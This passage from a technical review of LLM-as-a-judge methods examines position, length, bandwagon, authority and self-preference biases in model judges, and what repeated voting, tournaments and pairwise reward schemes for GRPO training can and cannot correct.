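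Other 2026 results are less encouraging. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdicts after the two answers were swapped in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges on edited images, Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5% when given the same query again. Results probably vary between studies partly because some compare more similar answers than others. Pan and colleagues report that position bias is strongest when the two answers are similar in quality, and in *Tampered ML*, where the designs are nearly identical, even the best judges often reversed their verdicts.

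Prompts do little to reduce this bias. Wang and colleagues tried a warning about specific biases, a general instruction to check for bias, and five worked examples, but none reliably helped. J1's consistency reward reduced flips but did not make single verdicts more accurate.

### Length

The simplest test for length bias is to count how often a judge picks the longer answer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This doesn't prove bias, since a longer summary may contain more of what matters. Comparing judges with people on the same pairs is more informative. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time, so people shared most of the apparent preference for length.

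A stricter test pads one answer without adding content. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answer, thinking made Qwen3's verdicts more consistent, though padding still changed more of them than any other cue. CALM also pads only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding appears unbiased. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer instead, all five of the 2026 judges switched their verdicts away from it too often, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padding.

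Conventional reward models show a similar reversal. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a model to expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. This made several recent reward models more likely to prefer a wrong answer to the correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Testing a judge for length bias therefore requires padding each answer in turn.

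### Majority opinion

Wang and colleagues tested for bandwagon bias by adding a sentence such as "90% of people believe option A is better", always in support of a wrong answer. The table shows their results in per cent, averaged over the four collections of each kind.

| Judge | Preference pairs: accuracy before | After | Verdicts unchanged | Factual questions: accuracy before | After | Verdicts unchanged |
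|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 65.8 | 89.8 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.8 | 37.3 | 60.8 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 67.5 | 39.8 | 67.3 | 55.3 | 52.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.3 | 38.8 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.3 | 49.8 | 76.5 | 83.0 | 80.8 | 87.5 |

R1's accuracy fell most on Emerton, from 73% to 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist the false majority better on factual questions but not on preference data. But on the preference pairs, each reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart, although GPT-4o lost the least of all. On the factual questions, no model lost more than about three points on average, so R1's advantage there came mostly from its higher initial accuracy. The factual averages are also uncertain for both reasoning models, because each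 has identical figures for history and psychology, which may be a copying error.

The traces suggest how a false claim about what most people prefer can change a verdict. In one example, both answers mention Captain Corelli's passion for music and romance, and the prompt includes the claim that 90% of people prefer answer A. R1's trace begins with the observation that the answers contain the same facts, so it will judge them on completeness. It then treats the majority's preference as a sign that it is missing something, looks again, and finds that A gives more context. It chooses A, partly because this agrees with the majority. The extra context could be a fair reason to prefer A, but R1 looked for it only after considering the majority's view. Wang and colleagues present a few such traces and don't report how common the pattern is.

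These results seem to conflict with Jayarao and colleagues' finding that thinking raised Qwen3's average consistency across several biases from about 85% to 91%. But the models, tasks and measures differ. Many of the RewardBench pairs that Qwen3 judged have a clearly better answer, and a verdict counts as consistent even if it is wrong both before and after the cue.

Accuracy can also fall sharply when the cue always supports the wrong answer. On Emerton, R1 changed 38% of its verdicts and its accuracy fell by 36 points, so about 37 of every 38 changes went from right to wrong. If the claimed majority had supported each answer equally often, many claims would have matched R1's original verdict and left it unchanged.

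Reasoning seems to weaken bandwagon bias without removing it. When measured by the share of unchanged verdicts, the bias was smaller with reasoning in both studies. That share was ten points higher for R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and about five points higher for Qwen3 with thinking on than with it off.

None of the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a clear bandwagon bias. A claim that most people preferred one answer changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, but 26 and 27 in 100 for two models built on it that return probabilities without writing any text. The larger effect may come from the lack of a written explanation, from the extra training that turned Qwen into these models, or from both.

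Wang and colleagues' three prompts did help against bandwagon bias. On Truthy, the false majority had lowered R1's accuracy from 63% to 50%. The general instruction to check for bias raised it to 57%, the specific warning to 68% and the worked examples to 75%. The last two figures are higher than R1's 63% without a false majority, so R1 may have just opposed the majority, which was always wrong. A test in which the majority was sometimes right would show whether this happened.

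### Claimed authority and irrelevant detail

On the factual questions, reasoning did not consistently protect judges from authority bias. The authority test attributes a wrong answer to an expert, such as a Harvard professor. This lowered R1's accuracy by 11 points on average and DeepSeek-V3's by 22. In the Llama family, however, the model trained on R1's reasoning lost more than the original, 20 points compared with 14.

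In a trace about the long-term effects of freeing the Russian serfs, R1 expresses doubt about the option that agriculture declined because serfs left farming, since according to the text most serfs stayed on the land. It then writes that a professor supports this option, and chooses it while still expressing uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer in the preference pairs. This sometimes improved accuracy, and R1's rose from 68% to 81% on Emerton. They suggest that the citation prompted the judge to check more carefully. A simpler explanation is that the judge treated the citation as unreliable and marked the answer down. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the better answer, which changed the verdicts of 2026 judges. They caution that some of the citations were implausible, so the judges may have been right to treat them as unreliable.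 Real citations would make a better test of this bias.

The effect of irrelevant detail is easier to interpret, because such detail should carry no weight. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". On Emerton, when the sentence was about the better answer, accuracy fell from 70% to 40% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 68% to 56% for R1. It fell by 20 points for Llama and by 4 for the Llama model trained on R1's reasoning. On factual questions, R1's accuracy never changed by more than 4 points. Jayarao and colleagues used a passage about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, and thinking raised consistency from 89.2% to 93.8%. Reasoning seems to help more reliably here than with authority, probably because a hiking trip is easy to recognise as irrelevant, while an expert's opinion could be real evidence.

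### Preference for the judge's own outputs

A judge may often prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's verdicts with gold judgments of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give that answer. If a model ranks its own answers second on average and the other judges rank them third, the difference of one rank counts as self-preference, however good the answers are.

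In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favored answers from related models by 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings. This self-preference was largest when GPT-5 judged answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. *Beyond the Surface* found less self-preference in larger models.

Reasoning does not reliably remove self-preference. An earlier study reported that reasoning before the verdict reduced it, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used a stricter baseline and found inconsistent effects, including increased self-preference in Qwen models. The judges were prompted to reason, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason.

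Judges can also share a preference for a style that isn't their own. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of model judges preferred stories by reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred them 55.2% of the time. The judges' preference was partly associated with surface style. Familiarity is an unlikely explanation, because the reasoning models' stories were less predictable, word by word, to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, than the other stories were.

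Detailed criteria may help more than reasoning does. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two model families scored answers against a rubric. The 5.6 Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while the Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. Both families scored Sonnet's answers higher, but the Luna judges did so by a wider margin, so neither family appeared to favour its own. Longer answers had no advantage. The test included only one model per family, so it can't rule out self-preference in general.

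### Does comparing two answers add bias?

These judges scored answers one at a time, which may have helped too. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Comparative Trap* that pairwise comparison itself strengthens superficial preferences. They tested judges on ordinary MT-Bench answers and on LLMBar-Adversarial, where one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human labels, in per cent.

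| Judge | Adversarial, pairwise | Adversarial, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | MT-Bench, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 52.4 | 60.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0 | 78.1 | 67.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 67.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 87.8 | 69.4 | 52.3 |

Pointwise scoring did better than pairwise comparison on the adversarial pairs, though only slightly for GPT-4o, and worse on MT-Bench. Explaining before choosing did not help on the adversarial pairs, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell to 63.0%. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's weakness but given it too little weight.

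Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly with four non-reasoning judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They had a model rewrite the MT-Bench answer that a judge had ranked lower so that it sounded more assertive, complex or flattering, without changing its facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores. Position bias doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers combined the results from both answer orders.

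Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since a confident or detailed answer can be more useful. A second test avoids this problem by having judges decide only which answer better follows a set of formatting rules. When both answers followed every rule, scoring them separately produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, but pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed it.

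Comparing two answers can make a superficial difference decisive. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer depends on its quality plus a small bonus for confident tone. Two equally good answers might then rate 6.0 and 6.2 on a seven-point scale. If the judge scores them separately in whole numbers, both get a 6, but if it compares them, the confident answer wins, however small the bonus, because nothing else separates them. Seeing both answers may also draw more attention to tone. Jeong and colleagues compare this to an interviewer who picks the more fluent of two candidates for an engineering job.

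However, a real difference of 0.2 points would also disappear in separate scores but decide a comparison. The models in *Tampered ML*, for example, found small flaws more reliably when they saw both designs. Comparison therefore makes a judge more sensitive to small differences of every kind, which helps if the pairs differ mostly in errors but not if they differ mostly in style.

Jeong and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both formats with PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer alone, then reads both analyses and compares the answers. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 68.0% to 78.1% on the adversarial pairs, but lowered it from 67.2% to 64.1% on MT-Bench. When the model wrote the same kind of analysis with both answers in view, it scored only 68.7% on the adversarial pairs, so most of the gain came from analysing the answers separately. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed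 on either set. Neither study tested a model trained to reason at length, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in reasoning judges.

### What judging both orders can detect

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts agree. This removes many unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' first verdicts on JudgeBench pairs were right 60% to 69% of the time when the judge picked the same winner in the second order, and 47% to 51% when it didn't. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports pairs with conflicting verdicts separately, as comparisons that the judge can't resolve.

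But agreement between the orders doesn't measure biases that don't depend on order. Suppose answer X is short and correct, while answer Y is long, wrong and written by the judge's own model. The table shows three judges, each with one bias strong enough to decide the verdict.

| The judge favours | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer | X | Y | The verdicts conflict, which reveals the problem |
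| The longer answer | Y | Y | The wrong answer wins |
| Its own model's answer | Y | Y | The wrong answer wins |

Averaging the two orders has the same limitation. Suppose X is better than Y by 1 point, but the judge adds 2 points to whichever answer comes first and 1.5 to Y for its length. X leads by 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 points when it comes first and trails by 2.5 when it comes second. The average is −0.5, so Y wins. Averaging cancels the effect of position but not the effect of length, which is the same in both orders.

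*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges from the Gemma, Yi, Llama and Qwen families. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and keeping only the pairs where the same answer won in both orders removed the effect of position. But in those pairs, the judges' preference for answers from their own family was roughly three times as large as in all pairs.

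## Can more judging compute correct the errors?

Developers can use more compute for judging by having the judge compare a pair in both orders, write a longer trace, give several verdicts on the same pair, or compare each answer with more opponents. Each method helps with some errors, but none helps when the judge reliably prefers the wrong answer.

The benefit of a longer trace depends on the model. In *Tampered ML*, higher effort settings improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested judges that grade one proof at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the right pass-or-fail decision on 84% of 200 proofs, whether it wrote about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof or 10,400. The longer traces quadrupled the cost and changed ten decisions, but the corrections and new errors cancelled out. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight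 model from OpenAI, improved from 72% at its lowest effort setting to 84% at its highest.

### Which errors repetition can correct

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, split a judge's error rate into bias and variance. Suppose a judge compares a correct solution with an incorrect one, and p is the probability that it ranks the incorrect one higher. Let Z be 1 when this happens and 0 when it doesn't. The average of Z is p and the ideal is 0, so the squared bias is p². The variance is the average of Z² minus the square of the average of Z. Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The two parts add up to the error rate:

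p = p² + p(1 − p)

The variance is largest when p is 0.5. It disappears when the judge always gives the same verdict, even if that verdict is wrong.

Suppose the judge gives three independent verdicts on a pair, each wrong with probability p, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong when at least two verdicts are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The table gives this probability for a pair the judge gets wrong 30% of the time and a pair it gets wrong 60% of the time.

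| | One verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3: error | 30.0% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| p = 0.3: squared bias + variance | 0.090 + 0.210 | 0.047 + 0.169 | 0.006 + 0.072 |
| p = 0.6: error | 60.0% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| p = 0.6: squared bias + variance | 0.360 + 0.240 | 0.420 + 0.228 | 0.568 + 0.186 |

Variance falls in both cases, so the verdicts become more consistent. But on the second pair, the judge becomes more consistently wrong.

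A real set of pairs contains both kinds. If half the pairs have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.6, the average error is 45% with one verdict, 43% with three and 42% with eleven. With many more verdicts it rises towards 50%, because the majority becomes right on nearly all the pairs with p = 0.3 and wrong on nearly all those with p = 0.6. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents the same effect for models that answer questions by majority vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that, on a set of hard science questions, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one small model and 66% for another.

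Experiments with repeated verdicts have found small gains. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B judged the 419 pairs of LLMBar. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one verdict and 48.2% with a majority of five, a difference of eight pairs. For the Qwen3 judges, errors on repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the verdicts on each pair are all right or all wrong. In the decomposition, p was close to 0 on some pairs and close to 1 on others, so voting could remove little variance. The MiniMax judges had correlations of about 0.7.

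Voting can still make an unstable judge more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small non-reasoning OpenAI models to judge 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority. It took a vote of 11 verdicts to match the 50-verdict majority with 95% probability, though that majority could itself be wrong.

*Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that single verdicts from reasoning judges are also noisy, and that majority voting is unreliable when the judge may declare a tie. It instead proposes a statistical model of all three outcomes (a win for either response, or a tie).

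However, majority voting may be less able to correct the errors that remain after reasoning. Althoubi had Qwen3 models answer each problem eight times, with thinking on and off. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Thinking also reduced the share of problems on which most answers were wrong, by a factor of 2.7 on average. The study tested problem solving rather than pairwise judging, but a judge that checks solutions by solving the problem itself could make the same mistake across traces. That would fit Radharapu and colleagues' finding that ten traces often agreed on the wrong verdict.

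### How tournaments spend their calls

Comparing each answer with more of the others helps when picking the best of many. Sixty-four answers form 2,016 pairs, so researchers usually compare only some of the pairs. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each comparison advances to the next round, so 63 comparisons are enough to pick one answer.

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) shows when a knockout works. Suppose a share s of the candidates is correct, and the judge picks the correct one with probability c when it meets an incorrect one. The share of correct candidates in the next round is then

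s + (2c − 1)(s − s²)

If a fifth of the candidates are correct, one round raises that share to 26.4% when c is 0.7 but lowers it to 16.8% when c is 0.4. More rounds therefore help only if the judge is right more than half the time, the same threshold as for majority voting. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a majority vote to settle each comparison in a tournament.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme like the Swiss system in chess, where players meet others with similar results. In each call, the model rates two of its own solutions from 1 to 10. Every candidate first gets a minimum number of comparisons. The remaining calls go to pairs with similar scores that have not yet been compared, since those comparisons should be the most informative about the ranking. A win counts in proportion to the rating gap. If a solution wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to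 6, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 0.86, whereas equal weights would give 0.5.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias cancels out on average. The top k candidates become pivots, and the method compares each pivot with every other candidate, including the other pivots. For N candidates, this takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons in total.

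The judge in this method scores both answers on a 20-point scale, and the program averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. On pairs of attempts at computer-terminal tasks, this judge was 74.7% accurate with one evaluation and 77.5% accurate with 16. A judge that gave whole-number scores was about as accurate with 16 averaged evaluations as this judge was with one.

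*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge summaries of up to 16 candidate solutions per call and has it pick the best. With 64 solutions, four calls produce four winners and a fifth call picks among them. Buvanesh and colleagues' own method, SCORPIO, also puts several candidates in one call, but the judge rates them all without eliminating any. SCORPIO divides the candidates into random groups, usually of four, and repeats this with new groups. A candidate's final score is the average of its ratings.

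| Method | What the judge does in one call | Which candidates meet | Calls for 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Compares two | Every pair | 2,016 |
| Knockout | Compares two | Winners meet winners | 63 |
| V1 | Rates two | Mostly those with similar scores | 64 to 192 |
| Pivot tournament, two pivots | Rates two | Ring neighbours, then everyone against the pivots | 189 |
| GenSelect, groups of 16 | Picks one of up to 16 | Winners meet winners | 5 |
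| SCORPIO, groups of four | Rates four | Random groups | 16 per round |

The number of calls is not a direct measure of compute, because a call with more candidates has a longer prompt and may need a longer trace.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested GenSelect on 256 competition mathematics problems, with QwQ-32B judging its own 64 solutions to each. Choosing the most common answer was right on 68.4% of the problems, scoring each solution separately on 69.1%, and GenSelect on 72.1%. Running GenSelect eight times and taking a majority vote raised its accuracy to 73.4%, and another run with 32 repetitions reached 73.0%. At least one of the 64 solutions was correct on 85.2% of the problems, so most of the gap between GenSelect and perfect selection remained after repetition.

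### What 20 rounds of scoring achieved

Buvanesh and colleagues measured how much of this remaining error is bias. They had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B write 128 solutions per problem and judge their own solutions. The problems were competition mathematics, programming and puzzles. GPT-OSS-20B used medium reasoning effort, while Qwen3.5-4B ran in non-thinking mode with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. To estimate p for each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, they ran the whole scoring procedure 20 times and counted a run as an error if the incorrect solution scored higher or tied.

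Variance generally fell as compute grew, while squared bias fell at first and then levelled off. Between rounds 10 and 20 of SCORPIO, variance fell by 19% to 28% and squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the error, depending on the model and task. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate from the trend in variance that this share would reach 91% to 99% as compute grows.

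That share is bound to be high, because averaging over enough rounds makes the judge order nearly every pair the same way each time, so p approaches 0 or 1 and all the remaining error counts as bias. The size of the remaining error is more informative. After 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-4B still misranked about 17% of the pairs in mathematics and 23% in programming. Across both models and all three tasks, the solution SCORPIO picked was correct 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than a perfect judge's choice.

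Bias fell at first for the same reason that voting helped in the p = 0.3 case. More rounds reduce the noise in the ratings, which makes a wrong ordering less likely if the correct solution has the higher average rating and more likely if the incorrect solution does. Random groups also shuffle the order of the solutions, so position bias should mostly average out.

V1's tournament had higher variance than random groups with the same compute, even when those groups were also pairs. Buvanesh and colleagues think this is because the tournament pairs similar candidates, which are harder to compare, so the judge's ratings are less consistent. But V1 sometimes had lower bias, as with GPT-OSS-20B on the programming problems. They don't explain why, but direct comparisons between close candidates may expose differences that ratings from separate groups miss. Overall, random pairs ranked solutions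 at least as well as the tournament at higher compute budgets.

Singh and colleagues had found the opposite, with V1 choosing a correct program for 76.3% of problems and random pairing for 72.5%, a difference of five problems. Their test used the same GPT-OSS-20B model and the same 131 programming problems, but only 16 candidates and 48 comparisons per problem. With so few comparisons, which candidates are compared may also matter more.

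Larger groups reduced variance faster because each call rated more candidates. Bias was highest when solutions were rated one at a time, but on the programming problems, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups, perhaps because keeping track of eight programs at once is hard. GenSelect's accuracy hardly changed between groups of two and groups of 16, but its judge read summaries of mathematics solutions, which are probably easier to compare than full programs.

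Generating more candidates can widen the gap between a model judge and a perfect one. When Buvanesh and colleagues increased the number of programs from 8 to 128, V1 chose a correct one slightly more often, but its gap to a perfect judge grew from about 5 points to 11. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* shows mathematically that if the judge's standard is far enough from the true one, adding candidates beyond some number can increase the error.

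The main experiments used small models, but Buvanesh and colleagues found a similar pattern when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at terminal tasks. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below a perfect judge's. The judge saw only summaries of the attempts, so missing details could explain some of the gap. Every judge in these tests evaluated its own work, so a misconception that produced a wrong solution could also lead the judge to accept it. All the tasks had checkable results. The split between bias and variance could be quite different for essays or advice, and measuring it would require trusted labels.

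### Changes that can reduce bias

To correct a pair that the judge usually gets wrong, developers have to change what the judge sees or how it decides. Showing it other solutions can be enough. In one of Buvanesh and colleagues' examples, the task was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Both 576 and 1/576 satisfy the equations, so the answer is 1/576, but 67 of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions gave 576 because they assumed that each number was greater than 1. When the model judged one of these wrong solutions alone, it scored the solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations. When it judged the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a score of 1 or 2 in 17 of 20. In one such group, another solution gave 1/576, and the judge noticed the unjustified assumption while comparing the answers.

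Using a different judge can also help. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's solutions, the error after 20 rounds fell from 17% to 7% of pairs in mathematics and from 23% to 13% in programming. The final choice was correct on 71.6% of programming problems, up from 57.0%. Much of this improvement probably came from GPT-OSS-20B being the stronger model. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen on the programming problems, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

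Combining judges has worked less well than this suggests, because different models still make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from or contradicts another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is therefore

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

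All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge at pairwise comparison. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found much the same when choosing among mathematical proofs. Replacing a weak judge with a better one therefore seems more promising than adding judges of mixed quality.

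Asking narrower questions is easier than finding a stronger judge. Kwok and colleagues split correctness into three criteria: whether an attempt met the requirements, whether its output matched the expected result, and whether the logs were free of errors. Accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with each criterion alone and 78.3% with the average of all three. Some of that gain may come simply from averaging three scores, which reduces noise.

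Developers can also train the judge. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose among solutions. The trained model did better than majority voting and the GenSelect prompt, with larger gains in mathematics than in code.

Training can make a judge stricter without making it much better at finding mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to grade proofs. On a test set of human-graded proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with a numerical answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, while the judge went from accepting 67% of the solutions with the right answer to accepting 17%. The researchers suspect that the model mostly learned to recognise proofs that looked incomplete.

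## How are comparisons turned into a reward?

A pairwise judge only picks the better of two answers, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer. Developers therefore have to decide which answers to compare and how to convert the results into rewards. These decisions can change which answers the policy learns to produce, even if the judge's verdicts stay the same.

Suppose a policy generates four answers to one request and a judge compares every pair. The win-rate reward is the simplest way to turn the judge's verdicts into numbers.

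| Answer | Beats | Loses to | Win rate | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D | 2/3 | +1 |
| B | C, D | A | 2/3 | +1 |
| C | D | A, B | 1/3 | −1 |
| D | A | B, C | 1/3 | −1 |

The mean win rate is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

### Cycles

The verdicts in this example contain a cycle, since A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. A judge that produces such cycles is called intransitive. The answers' win rates don't show this cycle. A and B have equal win rates although A beat B, and D ranks below A although D beat A.

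A cycle can arise if the judge applies different standards to different pairs, for example by preferring A to B for accuracy, B to D for clarity and D to A for brevity. Random noise can also cause a cycle. Three comparisons among three answers have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Repeating the comparisons helps distinguish the two causes, because a cycle caused by noise will often disappear.

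*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' preferences were intransitive on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of one baseline model. The ranking of models depended on the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other and then fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The study averaged each model's results over many requests, so intransitivity could be a worse problem in a rollout group, where an answer's reward may depend on only a few verdicts.

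### Comparing the group with one pivot

Comparing every pair of answers takes many calls to the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to use fewer calls as part of RLLM, a method that trains a policy with a reasoning model as the reward model. The judge reads two answers and scores each from 0 to 10. In the full version, it compares every pair in both orders, and an answer's reward is the average of all the scores it receives. This takes n(n − 1) calls for n answers, or 56 for a group of eight. In the reduced version, the judge compares one randomly chosen answer, the pivot, with each of the others in both orders. This takes 2(n − 1) calls, or 14 for eight answers.

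The choice of pivot can matter a lot. If D is the pivot in the example, B and C each have a win rate of 1, A has a win rate of 0, and D has a win rate of 1/3 because it won one of its three comparisons. The GRPO advantages are then −1.35 for A, 0.96 for B and C, and −0.58 for D. Training therefore discourages A the most and encourages C, although A beat C when the judge compared them directly.

But this error is not systematic. If A, B, C and D each took a turn as the pivot, A's rewards would be 2/3, 1, 1 and 0. These average 2/3, which is A's win rate over all pairs. The same holds for the other answers and for groups of any size. A random pivot therefore gives a noisy estimate of the win rate, and much of the noise should average out over many training steps. It doesn't cancel exactly, because GRPO normalises the rewards within each group before any averaging.

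Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 WildChat requests. The model was both policy and judge, and it generated eight answers to each request. The table gives the trained policies' scores, in per cent, on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a model judge compares answers with a baseline's. The length-adjusted score corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Reward | Calls for eight answers | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
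|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise scores | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | At least 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs of answers worked better than pointwise scoring on every measure. The comparison between the two formats is unusually clean because the judge, the policy and the requests were the same. But with all pairs, each answer's reward is an average of 14 scores, while a pointwise reward is a single score. Some of the gain may therefore come from averaging out noise rather than from showing the judge two answers together. The pivot results also suggest this. The judge again saw two answers at a time, but most answers received only two scores, and the policy did little better than with pointwise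 scoring. A run that averaged 14 pointwise scores per answer would help separate the two explanations.

The all-pairs reward also compared well with Skywork-Reward-V2, the conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model. A policy trained with Skywork scored 43.0% on AlpacaEval after the length adjustment, about the same as the policy trained with all pairs, but only 6.0% on the hard prompts and 8.4% on creative writing.

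For mathematics, Aggarwal and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time. The policy's average over five sets of competition problems rose from 35.2% to 41.9% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter judge, and to 43.4% when they first trained the judge on the policy's answers. Training the judge on answers from either of two other models made it more accurate on those models' answers, but a slightly worse reward than the untrained judge (41.1% and 40.4%). Pairwise judges may have the same weakness, because they also have to judge whatever the current policy writes.

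### A random reference with wins and losses only

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used a random reference to train models for creative writing in Chinese. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one answer from the rollout group and compares the rest with it. The judge scores both answers in each comparison, but BRPO keeps only the winner:

advantage_i = +1 if answer i scores higher than the reference, otherwise −1

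With D as the reference, A gets −1 while B and C get +1. A win by 9 to 3 counts the same as a win by 6 to 5.8. A group of eight responses needs seven calls if the judge compares each of the other seven with the reference once.

BRPO uses these values directly, without GRPO's normalisation, and Jia and colleagues justify this by arguing that the values average zero. This holds if two answers from the same policy are equally likely to win, but the average falls below zero if ties are common, because a tie counts as a loss. It also falls below zero in the version of BRPO that requires an answer to win two votes out of two. If the votes are independent, an answer as good as the reference wins both only a quarter of the time, so its average advantage is −0.5 and training discourages it.

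A very strong or very weak reference gives nearly every answer the same reward. BRPO therefore skips a request if the absolute value of the summed rewards exceeds 60% of the group size. In a group of 16, that happens when at least 13 rewards are the same. If the judge ranked all 16 answers consistently, BRPO would skip every request whose reference was among the best three or worst three answers, which is more than a third of requests.

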